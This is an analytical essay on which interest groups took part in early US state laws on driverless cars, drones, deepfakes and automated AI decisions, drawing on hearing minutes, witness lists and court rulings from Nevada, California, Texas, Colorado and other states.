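The texting bill also drew people whom the driverless-car bill did not. A deputy public defender opposed it because police officers could claim to have seen a phone in a driver's lap as a pretext for a stop. Brian LaVoie, whose 18-year-old daughter had died in a crash five months before, asked the senators to pass it. So did Kathleen Young, whose son had died that same month when a distracted driver hit his motorcycle, and who wanted the ban to cover laptops as well. These witnesses knew whom distracted driving had harmed, but in 2011 no family had lost someone to a driverless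 car. The first pedestrian to die after being hit by a self-driving test car, Elaine Herzberg, was killed in Arizona in 2018.

The senator running the hearing told the groups that wanted exemptions to work on an amendment and said he would appoint a subcommittee. The texting law that Nevada passed that year included the provision Google had asked for, under which a person in a lawfully operating autonomous vehicle does not count as driving it.

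### How AB 511 became law

Anyone who missed the April hearing had few chances to notice that AB 511 covered driverless cars. The bill's official title was "Revises certain provisions governing transportation". When the committee met to vote a week after the hearing, its policy analyst mostly described the electric-car provisions and remarked that the bill was "kind of two separate ideas", according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) for 14 April. The committee customarily took no testimony at such meetings, and it approved the bill without discussion.

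The Assembly's budget committee then took up AB 511. On 14 May, a General Motors lobbyist submitted an amendment, which appears in the exhibit list of the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Ways and Means* (2011). The committee voted unanimously ten days later. In the minutes of that vote (Nevada Legislature, 2011), the fiscal analyst describes AB 511 as a bill giving privileges to owners of plug-in cars and explains that General Motors wanted to let local governments charge for the cars' identifying stickers. Driverless cars do not come up in those minutes.

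In the Senate, the bill went to the finance committee instead of the transportation committee that had listened to Goldwater in February. The finance committee heard it on Saturday 4 June, and the full Senate passed it the following Monday. Under the final law, the electric-car privileges were set to expire on 1 January 2018, but the driverless-car provisions had no expiry date.

Seven legislators across the two houses voted against the bill. Each vote covered both halves of the bill, so the votes don't show whether they disliked driverless cars, electric-car parking or something else. They do show that a bill can have critics even when no organised group speaks against it at the main hearing.

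### From state standards to self-certification

Established carmakers soon took an interest. An attendance list from the Nevada Legislature (2013) shows that two representatives of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers attended a meeting of the Nevada Senate's transportation committee in March 2013. The list also includes Goldwater and representatives of the state's car dealers and of an association of limousine operators. Google's test cars were ordinary models, such as the Toyota Prius, that it had fitted with its own equipment. If one crashed, an injured person might sue the carmaker as well as Google. A 2013 Nevada law protected the original manufacturer from liability for certain injuries when another company had converted its vehicle.

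Four years later, Nevada rewrote its rules. The bill, AB 69, reached the Senate on 2 June 2017, and the transportation committee heard it at 7:53 that evening. Cory Hunt, from the governor's economic development office, presented it. Four witnesses each supported it in a single sentence. They represented Waymo (which grew out of Google's project), General Motors, the state's truckers and its car dealers. The committee approved the bill unanimously and ended its meeting at 8:18, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2017). The Senate passed it 21 to 0 two days later, as Plural Policy's *Revises provisions relating to autonomous vehicles* (2017) records.

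These minutes list no opponents, but they also don't show the chair asking for any, as the Assembly chair had in 2011. The bill had moved from one house to a hearing in the other within a day, so critics who weren't already following it had little time to prepare. People who were following it had evidently been negotiating, since Hunt told the committee that "all parties" had agreed to the final amendment.

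AB 69 changed the safety rules substantially. The 2011 law had directed the motor vehicle department to set minimum safety standards for autonomous vehicles and requirements for insurance and testing. Hunt said the bill would replace some of the department's authority and scale back "some safety standards that were previously established", which he called a more appropriate role for the state. He didn't list the standards, and no senator asked him to.

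Companies would instead vouch for their own vehicles. Hunt explained that a company had to certify that its fully autonomous vehicle could obey Nevada's traffic laws and that the driving system was safe and in good working order. The company also had to certify that the vehicle could pull over and stop safely if the system failed, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. A company that lied on the form would face civil and criminal penalties. These penalties give companies a reason to be truthful, but self-certification is a weaker check than a state standard because a company can sincerely believe that an unsafe vehicle is safe.

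Hunt also told the senators that humans cause 94% of vehicle fatalities, and that early adoption of the technology had already been shown to reduce deaths. The 94% figure comes from a federal survey of crashes, in which investigators identified the last event in the chain leading to each crash and traced it to the driver in 94% of cases. The survey report warned against treating that event as the cause. Nobody at the hearing had a reason to challenge the figure. A safety researcher could have pointed out the warning, and could have asked where anyone had shown a reduction in deaths when so few driverless cars were on the road.

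The bill gave its supporters good reasons to be satisfied. Truckers got permission for platooning, in which electronically linked trucks follow each other closely to save fuel, and an exemption from the ordinary rule against following too closely. Waymo and General Motors got clear authority for commercial service. Cab companies did not testify, but the bill let them apply to run driverless ride services on the same terms as ride-hailing companies. According to the summary in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada 2017 AB69 Enrolled* (2017), state regulators must let licensed carriers use fully autonomous vehicles in certain circumstances. This supports the idea that cab owners had come to see driverless cars as something they might operate themselves. Cab drivers got no comparable provision, and again no union was present at the hearing.

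One of the supporters, MacKay, now spoke for the car dealers. As a regulator in 2011, MacKay had told the Assembly that safety mattered "a thousand times more" than fair competition.

Hunt said that 33 states had introduced driverless-car legislation in 2017, up from 20 the year before, and that 16 had passed laws by that point. He said AB 69's language was similar to rules considered in Colorado, Michigan, Florida and Georgia. When states borrow from each other like this, a company that helps write one state's bill can influence several others. A group that misses the first hearing may have to contest similar wording in many states.

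### Objections in California and Florida

Unlike Nevada's first driverless-car law, California's drew public objections from two organisations outside the technology industry. Governor Jerry Brown signed the California law, SB 1298, at Google's headquarters in September 2012. It allowed companies to test driverless cars on public roads with a person ready to take over, and required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for wider use.

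The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers complained that the bill did not protect a carmaker when someone else converted one of its vehicles, perhaps without its knowledge. The alliance had a concentrated interest, since its members could face large lawsuits over equipment they had not designed. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, represented a diffuse interest. It feared that Google would use the cars to collect data on where people went, and wanted the law to restrict the company to collecting only the information the car needed to drive. It urged Brown to veto the bill.

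Neither got what it wanted. The final law requires manufacturers to tell buyers in writing what information the driverless technology collects, but it does not limit collection to what the car needs. Still, an organised consumer group took part in the debate over a permissive law on an unfamiliar technology, which the simplest version of client politics would not predict. Consumer Watchdog was already campaigning against Google over privacy, so it could apply an existing argument to a new product. No group with a similar long-running dispute with Google took part in Nevada's hearings.

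Florida passed HB 1207 in the spring of 2012, a few months before California acted. The law declared that the state did not prohibit driverless cars, and required companies to have $5 million of insurance before testing them. It also gave carmakers a protection they failed to get in California. If another company converted a vehicle to drive itself, the original manufacturer could be liable only for defects that were there when it built the vehicle. An injured person could still sue the company that did the conversion, but would find it harder to recover money from the carmaker, which might be much richer.

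Some opposition in Florida surfaced after the bill passed. Its sponsor, Representative Jeff Brandes, ran for the state Senate that summer. A political committee supporting his Republican primary opponent ran an advertisement in which it mocked driverless cars and questioned whether they would stop for pedestrians. Brandes won. The advertisement was crude, but it brought a safety question to voters, very few of whom would have followed the bill in committee.

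### Michigan's fight over who could take part

Michigan's laws of December 2016 went further than the early ones by allowing companies to operate vehicles on public roads with no driver inside. They also let companies offer rides in fleets of automated vehicles. The first draft of this provision allowed only motor vehicle manufacturers to run such fleets. General Motors and Ford, both based in the state, would easily qualify, but Google, Uber and Lyft did not manufacture cars for sale.

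After technology companies objected, legislators widened the definition of a manufacturer. Under the final law, a company that developed automated driving systems could qualify if it had tested its vehicles for at least a million miles on public roads with a human operator and held at least $10 million in insurance. Google had already driven well over a million miles. A small start-up would have found the threshold much harder to meet, and start-ups founded later had no chance to object to it while the law was being written.

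Organised interests fought over Michigan's bills, but the companies mainly disagreed about who could enter the market. Neither version of the definition gave pedestrians much protection. The requirement to have driven a million automated miles may have kept out inexperienced companies, but carmakers could qualify through their existing business instead.

The dispute moved to other states in 2017, where General Motors promoted similar bills and Waymo, Uber and Lyft lobbied against versions that favoured carmakers. In Nevada that June, General Motors and Waymo both supported AB 69, which accommodated both companies, unlike Michigan's first draft.

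### When the drivers' unions arrived

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, was absent from the 2011 hearings. The difficulty of forming an organisation can't explain this, because the union dates from 1903 and already had a staff and long experience of state politics. Driverless trucks probably seemed too remote to take its attention away from contract disputes and other bills. That changed as companies began testing heavy trucks on motorways and carrying paying passengers in cities.

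In California, the union backed AB 316, a 2023 bill to require a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. It passed both houses by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law gave the motor vehicle department enough authority to regulate these vehicles. That authority came from SB 1298, the law legislators passed in 2012, before the unions took much interest in the subject.

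The next year, the union backed a package of three bills, which it said would protect "good jobs and public safety". AB 2286 would have required human operators in heavy vehicles, as the union had demanded before, and AB 3061 would have made companies report more about crashes and other incidents. SB 915 would have required companies to get local approval before starting service, according to the Teamsters' *Teamster-Endorsed AV Safety Bills Pass Assembly Transportation Committee* (2024). All three bills cleared their first committees in April. In a Teamsters press release (2024), union official Lindsay Dougherty welcomed SB 915's progress as a chance for residents to decide whether they wanted the vehicles in their neighbourhoods.

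None of the three bills became law. Newsom vetoed AB 2286 and AB 3061, and SB 915 failed in the Assembly. The incident-reporting bill would have given the public more information about safety, whatever its effect on jobs, so the union's arrival added support for the public's diffuse interest in safety as well as for the union's own members. Those interests can conflict. To protect jobs, a union would have reason to oppose removing human operators from driverless trucks even if the trucks turned out to be safer without them.

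In 2025, Nevada considered SB 395, which would have required a trained person with a commercial driver's licence aboard certain heavy autonomous vehicles. The Teamsters and other unions supported it at an Assembly hearing in May, while driverless-vehicle companies and the truckers' association opposed it, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill requiring CDL-trained human operator on heavy autonomous vehicles* (2025), an AI-generated summary with a notice that it may contain mistakes. The exhibits listed in FastDemocracy's *Revises provisions relating to autonomous vehicles* (2025) confirm much of the opposition, including letters from a coalition of autonomous trucking companies, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the technology trade group TechNet, and testimony from Tesla. Enos wrote against the bill for the Nevada Trucking Association. He had asked for a radio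 exemption in 2011 and supported AB 69 in 2017, so his members' interest in the technology had become much more direct.

The Senate passed SB 395 by 14 votes to 7. The Assembly committee sent it to the floor without recommending it, and members postponed it from day to day until a deadline rule stopped it on 24 May. The full Assembly never voted on it, so the groups that wanted to change the existing rules lost. Nevada finally had organised groups on both sides of a driverless-vehicle bill, fourteen years after AB 511.

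Unions have had more success stopping bills. In 2026, they blocked driverless-vehicle bills in at least eight states. This fits how legislatures work. Where companies still needed a new law, unions had to stop the bill at only one stage, whereas in Nevada and California, which already had permissive laws, they had to get a new bill through every stage.

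## Why did the first drone bills draw a different crowd?

In 2013, two years after Nevada's driverless-car bill went through its hearings unopposed, legislators in 43 states introduced 118 bills and resolutions on drones. Sixteen bills became law, in 13 states, according to an October count by the National Conference of State Legislatures quoted in The New American's *What States Are the Drones Watching?* The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2013) counted about 96 bills and found that the vast majority concerned privacy. Nine of the 13 states restricted drones, according to the California State Assembly's *Recent State Drone Legislation*. The other four (Hawaii, Maryland, Nevada and North Dakota) only funded drone programmes.

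States did not license a drone industry, largely because they lacked the power to. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls American airspace, so a company that wanted to fly drones for money needed its permission. Congress had already passed the permissive law in February 2012, ordering the FAA to open the airspace to drones by September 2015. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, went to the states because states write traffic rules and license drivers.

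States could still decide what their own police did with drones, and existing law gave residents little protection. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2013) cites two cases in which the Supreme Court found that police did not conduct a search when they looked down at areas near homes from aircraft at 400 and 1,000 feet. Legislators who wanted police to get a warrant before using a drone could not count on the courts to require one.

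### Privacy groups and the police

In Virginia, the ACLU's state branch helped start the legislation, announcing in July 2012 that it was working on a drone bill with Todd Gilbert, a Republican delegate. Their bill would have limited police use, required public notice and restricted how long agencies could keep images. Legislators merged it into a simpler proposal for a two-year moratorium, which passed the House by 83 votes to 16, while the Senate passed a similar measure by 36 to 2. The ACLU of Virginia's *Virginia House of Delegates and Senate Approve Two-Year Moratorium on Drones* lists the other supporters, including the Virginia Tea Party Patriots Federation, the Virginia Campaign for Liberty, the Farm Bureau and the Virginia Poultry Federation.

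The farm groups probably had their own reason to support the moratorium in the Virginia General Assembly's *S 1331* (2013), which covered regulatory agencies as well as the police and so kept inspectors from flying drones over farms. Several law enforcement organisations opposed the bills, according to The Washington Post's *Both Chambers of VA General Assembly Approve 2-Year Moratorium*. In a news story carried by the Virginia Public Access Project, John Jones of the state's sheriffs' association called drones "an officer safety issue" but acknowledged the civil-liberties concerns. Drone industry representatives warned of economic harm, and the ACLU of Virginia replied that the moratorium did not restrict private development or testing.

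Florida's SB 92 was essentially identical to a bill that Senator Rand Paul had filed in Congress in 2012, which never got out of committee. State senator Joe Negron's original version of SB 92 would have barred police from gathering evidence with drones, even with a judge's warrant, unless the federal homeland security secretary found a high risk of a terrorist attack.

The Florida Police Chiefs Association sent committee staff a memo on 12 December 2012, nearly five weeks before the first hearing. In it, chiefs described using drones in hostage situations, searches of woods and water, and car chases, and one said drones could do the work of police aircraft at a fraction of the cost. At the hearing, Senator Joe Negron added exceptions for warrants and for emergencies in which swift action could save a life, prevent serious damage to property, or stop a suspect from escaping or destroying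 evidence. The ACLU and the state's public defenders supported the bill. Lobbyists for the sheriffs and police chiefs thanked Negron for the changes but did not endorse it (Sunshine State News, *Sen. Joe Negron Scores Early Victory for 'Top Priority' Anti-Drone Bill*, 2013).

Police groups objected early to SB 92 and won most of what they needed. The committee approved the bill 7 to 0. The full House later passed it unanimously and without debate, according to FlaglerLive. Judged by the votes alone, the bill looks as uncontroversial as Nevada's driverless-car law.

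They also had little to lose at the time. The Miami-Dade police owned two drones but had not flown either on a real operation, and officials in Polk County had given up on theirs in 2010 because of the cost of meeting federal rules. According to the staff analysis, SB 92 did not restrict commercial or private drones, so photographers, farmers and most drone companies had no strong reason to come.

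### The hearing on Texas HB 912

Texas legislators tried to restrict private drones as well as police ones, and a much wider range of groups turned up. HB 912, by Representative Lance Gooden, made it a crime to photograph a person or private land from a drone "with the intent to conduct surveillance". It also let landowners and tenants sue.

The Texas House's *Witness List* (2013) for the hearing on 26 March names 22 supporters and 23 opponents, not counting repeated entries. Sixteen of the supporters gave no affiliation. The others included members of Texans for Accountable Government, a county taxpayers' group and the state's criminal defence lawyers. These supporters are a partial exception to Olson's theory, although most of them made very little effort. Only two testified, compared with ten opponents, and the other supporters just registered their support.

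The opponents included the police departments of Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, the drone maker DJI, Boeing, licensed private investigators and several press organisations. Texans for Lawsuit Reform, which campaigns to limit civil lawsuits, also objected.

The ACLU is missing from this list, although it sent a witness to the same committee on the same day. The Texas House's list for HB 1608, a bill on police access to phone-location data, includes Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Austin group. They may have preferred to focus on that bill, or disliked HB 912's limits on private photographers. Either way, the privacy coalition in Texas was mostly individuals and small local groups.

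### Who got an exemption?

The final law has 19 exemptions. The table below lists them in the order used in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 912* and compares them with both witness lists, including the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2013) for 13 May. "Committee" marks exemptions already in the version that the House committee sent to the floor, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. No. 912*. A match shows only that an organisation with a plausible interest took part, because witness lists do not record what anyone asked for. Texas lists people who take no side as speaking "on" a bill, and the table calls them neutral.

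| | Exempt images | First appears | Matching organisation on a witness list |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | University research | Committee | Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi (neutral) |
| 2 | Federal drone test sites | Committee | Same university and the City of Corpus Christi (both neutral) |
| 3 | Military operations | Committee | None |
| 4 | Satellite mapping | House floor | None |
| 5 | Electricity and gas utilities' work | House floor | Oncor, an electric utility (for, in the Senate only) |
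| 6 | Owner or occupier of the land consents | Committee, in a stricter form | None |
| 7 | Police have a warrant | Committee | Police and defence lawyers attended, but no clear match |
| 8 | Listed police uses, such as pursuits and crime scenes | Committee, later widened | Police departments (against); Department of Public Safety (neutral) |
| 9 | Disasters, emergencies and air sampling | Committee; air sampling on House floor | Possibly the Department of Public Safety |
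| 10 | Spills of hazardous materials | Committee | None |
| 11 | Firefighting | Committee | None |
| 12 | Rescuing someone in imminent danger | Committee | No clear match |
| 13 | Licensed brokers marketing property | Committee | None |
| 14 | Anything within 25 miles of the US border | Committee | No clear match |
| 15 | Below eight feet in a public place, without magnification | Committee | None |
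| 16 | Public land and people on it | Committee | Press groups benefit, but no clear match |
| 17 | Pipeline owners' inspections and repairs | House floor | None |
| 18 | Oil pipeline safety and rig protection | House floor | None |
| 19 | Port security | House floor | None |

Pipeline and port operators got three exemptions without appearing on either list. During the floor debate, Representative Bryan Hughes proposed exempting oil pipeline safety and ports, according to The Texas Tribune's *Drone Surveillance Measure Soars Through House* (2013). The House added several exemptions in response to the utility industry's concerns, according to the Texas Civil Justice League's *Heavily Amended Drone Bill Passed to Third Reading*. Companies had evidently reached legislators without testifying. Oncor is recorded as appearing only once, in support, four days after the House had given utilities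 what they wanted. The Texas Observer's *At Deadline, Anti-Drone Bill Flies Through House* says the satellite clause allows imaging by Google, which was not on either list.

News organisations, by contrast, got no exemption for newsgathering, although six of their representatives opposed the bill in the House and four people from press and open-government groups opposed it in the Senate. The law's general exemptions for public land and consent help journalists only in some cases. For example, a reporter covering a fire in a private apartment block might not be able to rely on either.

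Counting the exemptions makes some of them seem more valuable than they were. Clause 17 covers pipeline owners only if they do not intend to conduct surveillance, but without that intent there was no offence anyway. The clause may have reassured companies that feared lawsuits, while making little difference to what they could legally do.

The bill's wording matches the testimony most closely on lawsuits. The committee version allowed one plaintiff to recover up to $50,000 for a single occurrence. The final law replaced this with fixed penalties of $5,000 for taking images and $10,000 for distributing them, and allowed actual damages only if someone distributed the images with malice. Mike Hull of Texans for Lawsuit Reform testified against the bill in March but was neutral in May, after the House had lowered the penalties.

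Drone makers got a mixed result. The final law does not apply to making or selling drones. The House had also exempted images that manufacturers took during testing, but negotiators from the two houses removed that clause, according to the Texas House's *Resolution* (2013). Neither DJI nor Boeing was on the Senate's witness list. The House also passed exemptions for ranching, farming, land surveying, oil exploration and air shows. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2013) still listed them on 13 May, but the final law does not include them.

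Police wanted an exemption for any legitimate law enforcement purpose. Gooden persuaded the House to reject it, arguing that it would defeat the point of the bill. But legislators widened the list of permitted police uses to include road accidents and high-risk tactical operations. In return, larger police agencies that used drones had to publish reports on their flights every two years, which neither house's version had required.

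The border exemption left everyone in El Paso, Laredo and Brownsville without the law's protection. No border city or residents' group appears on either witness list. A large group with a clear stake could therefore go unrepresented even at a crowded hearing. Legislators have since removed the exemption.

### The photographers go to court

The National Press Photographers Association, the Texas Press Association and a reporter, Joseph Pappalardo, sued in September 2019. One of their lawyers, Alicia Calzada, had testified against HB 912 for the photographers in 2013. Steven McCraw, one of the officials they sued, had registered as a neutral witness on the bill as head of the Department of Public Safety.

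By then, legislators had also made it a crime to fly drones below 400 feet over sites such as refineries, prisons and large stadiums. FAA rules generally kept small drones below that height, so the photographers argued that the two rules together amounted to a ban. Legislators had exempted flights with a "commercial purpose" but had not defined the term, and the photographers understood it to exclude journalism.

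The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2022), described how the law had affected photojournalists. In 2018, a police officer warned the video journalist Guillermo Calzada about criminal penalties after he used a drone to film the scene of an apartment fire. The photographer Brandon Wade could not film the Texas Rangers' new ballpark by drone for a newspaper, although the team used the same kind of footage for its own publicity. In March 2022, the court ruled that the law's restrictions on images and on flights violated the First Amendment and were unconstitutionally vague, and it ordered officials not to enforce them. The Dallas Morning News then dropped its policy against drone photography.

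A federal appeals court reversed the decision. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, wrote that flying a drone over a stadium is not speech. Photography does get some protection, but the court held that the image rules served an important public interest, privacy, without restricting much more speech than necessary. The rules restricted how someone took a picture rather than what was in it, so a photographer could legally take the same picture from a helicopter or a tall ladder. Because officials had not prosecuted the photographers and were not about to, the photographers could not challenge the law as vague.

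The decision still allowed a journalist to challenge a particular prosecution later. On 7 October 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the photographers' appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Press Photographers Association v. Higgins* (2024). Willett counted at least 21 exemptions by then. Legislators had added land surveyors, engineers and insurers, but still not the press.

Media groups had more success when they could stop a bill. In 2014, a Louisiana House committee voted 7 to 6 to reject limits on drones over private property after media and environmental organisations called the limits too broad (Associated Press, 2014). Helena Moreno, a former news reporter, cast the deciding vote.

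### Drone companies turn to the states

As drones became cheaper, more of the bills concerned private flights, and companies had more to lose from state law. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Essex, 2016), an overview for state legislators, listed hunting, criminal penalties and weapons among the bills' subjects, alongside privacy and police use. In 2015, California legislators passed SB 142, which would have made it trespass to fly a drone less than 350 feet above private land without permission. Drone and technology companies opposed it. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it, warning of "burdensome litigation" for hobbyists and for businesses with federal approval. A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill, opposed by police groups, that would have required warrants for most police drone surveillance.

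City rules were another problem for the industry, since a delivery drone can cross several cities in one trip. The FAA chose in 2016 not to include a general preemption clause in its drone rules, and said that state or local governments might be best placed to handle some matters, including privacy. Drone companies and trade associations therefore supported state laws that preempted city rules, which would give them more uniform rules to follow. Oregon had passed such a provision in 2013. Arizona and Virginia followed in 2016, and Florida and Texas in 2017, with various exceptions. The Texas law also protected other industries from being filmed, by adding oil drilling sites and large animal feeding operations to the places that drones could not fly over.

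Police departments also returned once they relied on drones. In 2021, Florida legislators let police fly them over crowds of 50 or more. Two years later, Illinois relaxed its 2013 restrictions to allow flights over parades and similar events, after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park.

Where drones are made has since become a separate dispute. When Florida stopped public agencies from using drones made by the Chinese company DJI in 2023, police and fire departments complained that the approved replacements were more expensive and less reliable. This put public agencies and DJI on the same side, as they had been against HB 912. Legislators in several other states proposed similar bans in 2025. Concern about intrusion also persisted. A Florida bill that year would have let people use reasonable force against a drone watching them from less than 500 feet above their property.

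### What explains the contrast with driverless cars?

Americans could easily imagine drones as a threat because they knew them from military strikes and surveillance abroad, and legislators in both parties spoke of "Big Brother". Very few people had experienced police surveillance by drone, however, so the supporters in Florida and Virginia were reacting to a harm they expected. A vivid and familiar fear can bring people to a hearing before the harm occurs, which weakens the idea that the public stays away from a first law because nobody has been hurt yet.

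Writing letters and negotiating amendments takes organisations as well as fear. The ACLU already campaigned for warrants and Tea Party groups already opposed government power, so each could apply an old argument to drones, as Consumer Watchdog had done with Google's cars. But existing organisations do not always take part. The Teamsters, for example, had stayed away from Nevada's 2011 hearings.

The bills' restrictions best explain who opposed them. SB 92 and the Virginia moratorium restricted police use of drones, and police groups objected. HB 912 also restricted photographers and exposed companies to lawsuits, so they objected too. Nevada's 2011 texting ban had also drawn objections, unlike its driverless-car bill. Wilson's typology predicts this opposition, but it also predicts that most of the many people who benefit from a restriction will not take part. In these three states, some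 of them did take part, or had someone speak for them, because the fear was familiar and organisations were already working on privacy.

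## Who took part in the first state laws on deepfakes and automated decisions?

In 2019, state legislators began passing laws on two uses of AI, deepfakes and automated decisions. Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In automated decisions, software helps decide who gets a job, loan, insurance policy or home. Laws on both subjects are mostly restrictive, but they restrict different people. A deepfake law mainly restricts people who make or spread fakes, who have no trade association. A law on automated decisions puts duties on insurers, hospitals, banks and employers, most of which already pay lobbyists.

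The number of AI bills has grown quickly. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues counted 181 state bills between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. R Street, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, reported that legislators proposed more than 900 bills in less than three months in 2025, most of them in the states. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted around 100 measures that year. Totals vary with what each researcher treats as an AI bill, but most bills fail on any count.

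### Deepfake laws and their exemptions

In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video to injure a candidate or influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote. The law was a few lines long and had no exemptions for news or satire. California passed a longer law on deceptive recordings of candidates the same year. The ACLU of California and the state's newspaper publishers opposed it on free-speech grounds.

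The California law let candidates sue over unlabelled fakes that someone maliciously distributed within 60 days of an election. It exempted satire and parody, news outlets that warned their audience that a recording might be fake, and broadcasters that were paid to air a fake. It also preserved the protection that federal law gives websites for what their users post. Broadcasters had an unusually good reason to want an exemption, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own advertisements. Without the exemption, a station could face a lawsuit for airing an advertisement it had no right to refuse.

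In 2018, Disney and the film studios' trade association had a similar worry about a New York bill on digital copies of performers, which the actors' union backed. They argued that it would interfere with films about real people. The bill was narrowed before it became law in 2020. Its rule on digital replicas covers only performers who have died, and a studio can avoid liability with a clear disclaimer. The law also lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, which posed much less of a problem for studios.

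Record companies and musicians promoted Tennessee's 2024 law against copying people's voices with AI, which passed 93 to 0 in the House and 30 to 0 in the Senate. The law has exceptions for news, satire and portrayals of real people in films, to the extent that the First Amendment protects these uses.

These votes probably reflect real agreement about the harm. Victims of sexual deepfakes know they have been harmed, as the bereaved parents at Nevada's texting hearing did, and legislators can easily imagine a fake of themselves appearing the week before an election. Broadcasters, studios and websites mostly objected to being liable for other people's fakes or for their own ordinary work. A sponsor gives up little by exempting them, because the law's main target is still the person who made the fake. Later critics, including the social media company X, took their objections to court.

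### Hiring, bail, insurance and faces

Legislators could also agree on automated decisions at first, if a bill required little. In 2019, Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring, requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. A House committee approved the bill without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment required companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Several Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

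*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces the Illinois laws and three others through hearings and votes. In Idaho, a 2019 bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The American Bail Coalition was a leading promoter of the bill. It represents bail insurers, who would lose business if courts released more people without bail. The state's criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill because they thought it would delay bail reform. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After legislators disputed whether bias was a problem, the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule giving the public access to information about how the software worked. The amended bill passed unanimously.

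The other two cases came from Colorado. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance algorithms or asked for large exclusions. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported the bill, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and only the Security Industry Association and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI opposed it. Republicans split on the bill. Insurers had lobbied in Colorado for decades, whereas Clearview was five years old and its police customers disagreed among themselves.

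Jacobson and her co-authors argue that AI had no settled place in party politics, which let bill sponsors choose how to present it. Sponsors could talk about transparency instead of racial bias, rely on academics whom both parties respected, and ask for notices instead of audits. They could also attach a bill to whichever established policy area was least divisive, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". The parties divided when bills addressed racial discrimination directly or demanded more than disclosure, and as AI developers coordinated their lobbying.

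The study also surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues therefore say some of the early agreement may be "pseudo-consensus". A Republican might vote for a notice requirement as all the regulation needed, while a Democrat votes for it as a first step. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, so the percentages are rough. The case studies also leave out bills that failed.

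Votes on a larger set of bills show a similar change. Parinandi and colleagues had two people classify each bill that reached a recorded vote as consumer protection or something else, usually economic development. They analysed about 3,000 legislators' votes from 2019 to 2022, allowing for each legislator's ideology and conditions in the state. On consumer-protection bills, being a Republican lowered the estimated chance of a yes vote from 99.8% to 84%. The other bills showed no clear party pattern. In 2019, the parties were less divided on AI votes than on the average state vote, but by 2022 they were more divided.

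An 84% chance of support is still high, partly because the researchers mainly used votes on final passage, and party leaders rarely bring a bill that far unless they expect it to pass. Such votes are also a poor guide to whether outside groups objected. The 2021 insurance bill, for example, became law even though a whole industry opposed it.

### A draft for many states

Colorado's SB 24-205, the first broad state law on automated decisions, grew out of a bipartisan group of about 30 lawmakers from different states, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit partly funded by technology companies, organised the group. By March 2025, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had members from more than 45 states, and similar bills were pending in about a dozen states, according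 to R Street.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado bill, said he had worked with colleagues in Connecticut on uniform language so that companies would not face a different rule in each state. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that IBM and Microsoft supported the Connecticut bill.

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a large part in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and insurance. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. Companies using the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy, review each system every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision about them and offer an appeal.

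### Who testified on SB 24-205?

Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. Before the first hearing, more than 100 businesses, developers and entrepreneurs objected that legislators were rushing the bill and had not consulted small companies. Denver7 reported their objections from a press release by the RXN Group, which was also registered to lobby on the bill for Google. The small companies' complaints may have been sincere, but they had professional help in publicising them.

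At the Senate hearing on 24 April, Kyle Shannon, the head of a Denver video company, said the bill would put Colorado businesses at a serious disadvantage. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, testified that it isn't always possible to find the cause of a discriminatory result or decide who is responsible. Marshall suggested strengthening civil-rights laws instead. The attorney general's office, the ACLU, the Colorado Technology Association and the governor's technology office all asked for amendments. The committee approved the bill 3 to 2 along party lines.

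The House hearing took place on the evening of Saturday 4 May. Seventeen witnesses spoke in just under an hour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). One supported the bill, four opposed it, one was neutral and eleven wanted to amend it. Those eleven included bankers, insurers, hospitals, technology companies and the ACLU, and they would not all have wanted the same amendments.

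Two of the four opponents represented organised labour. One was the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, and the other was a witness for the Alphabet Workers Union and a local labour council. The unions probably thought the bill too weak, since the AFL-CIO later opposed delaying the law. Rodriguez complained of hearing both that the bill went too far and that it didn't go far enough. Counting the unions and businesses together as opponents would hide this disagreement.

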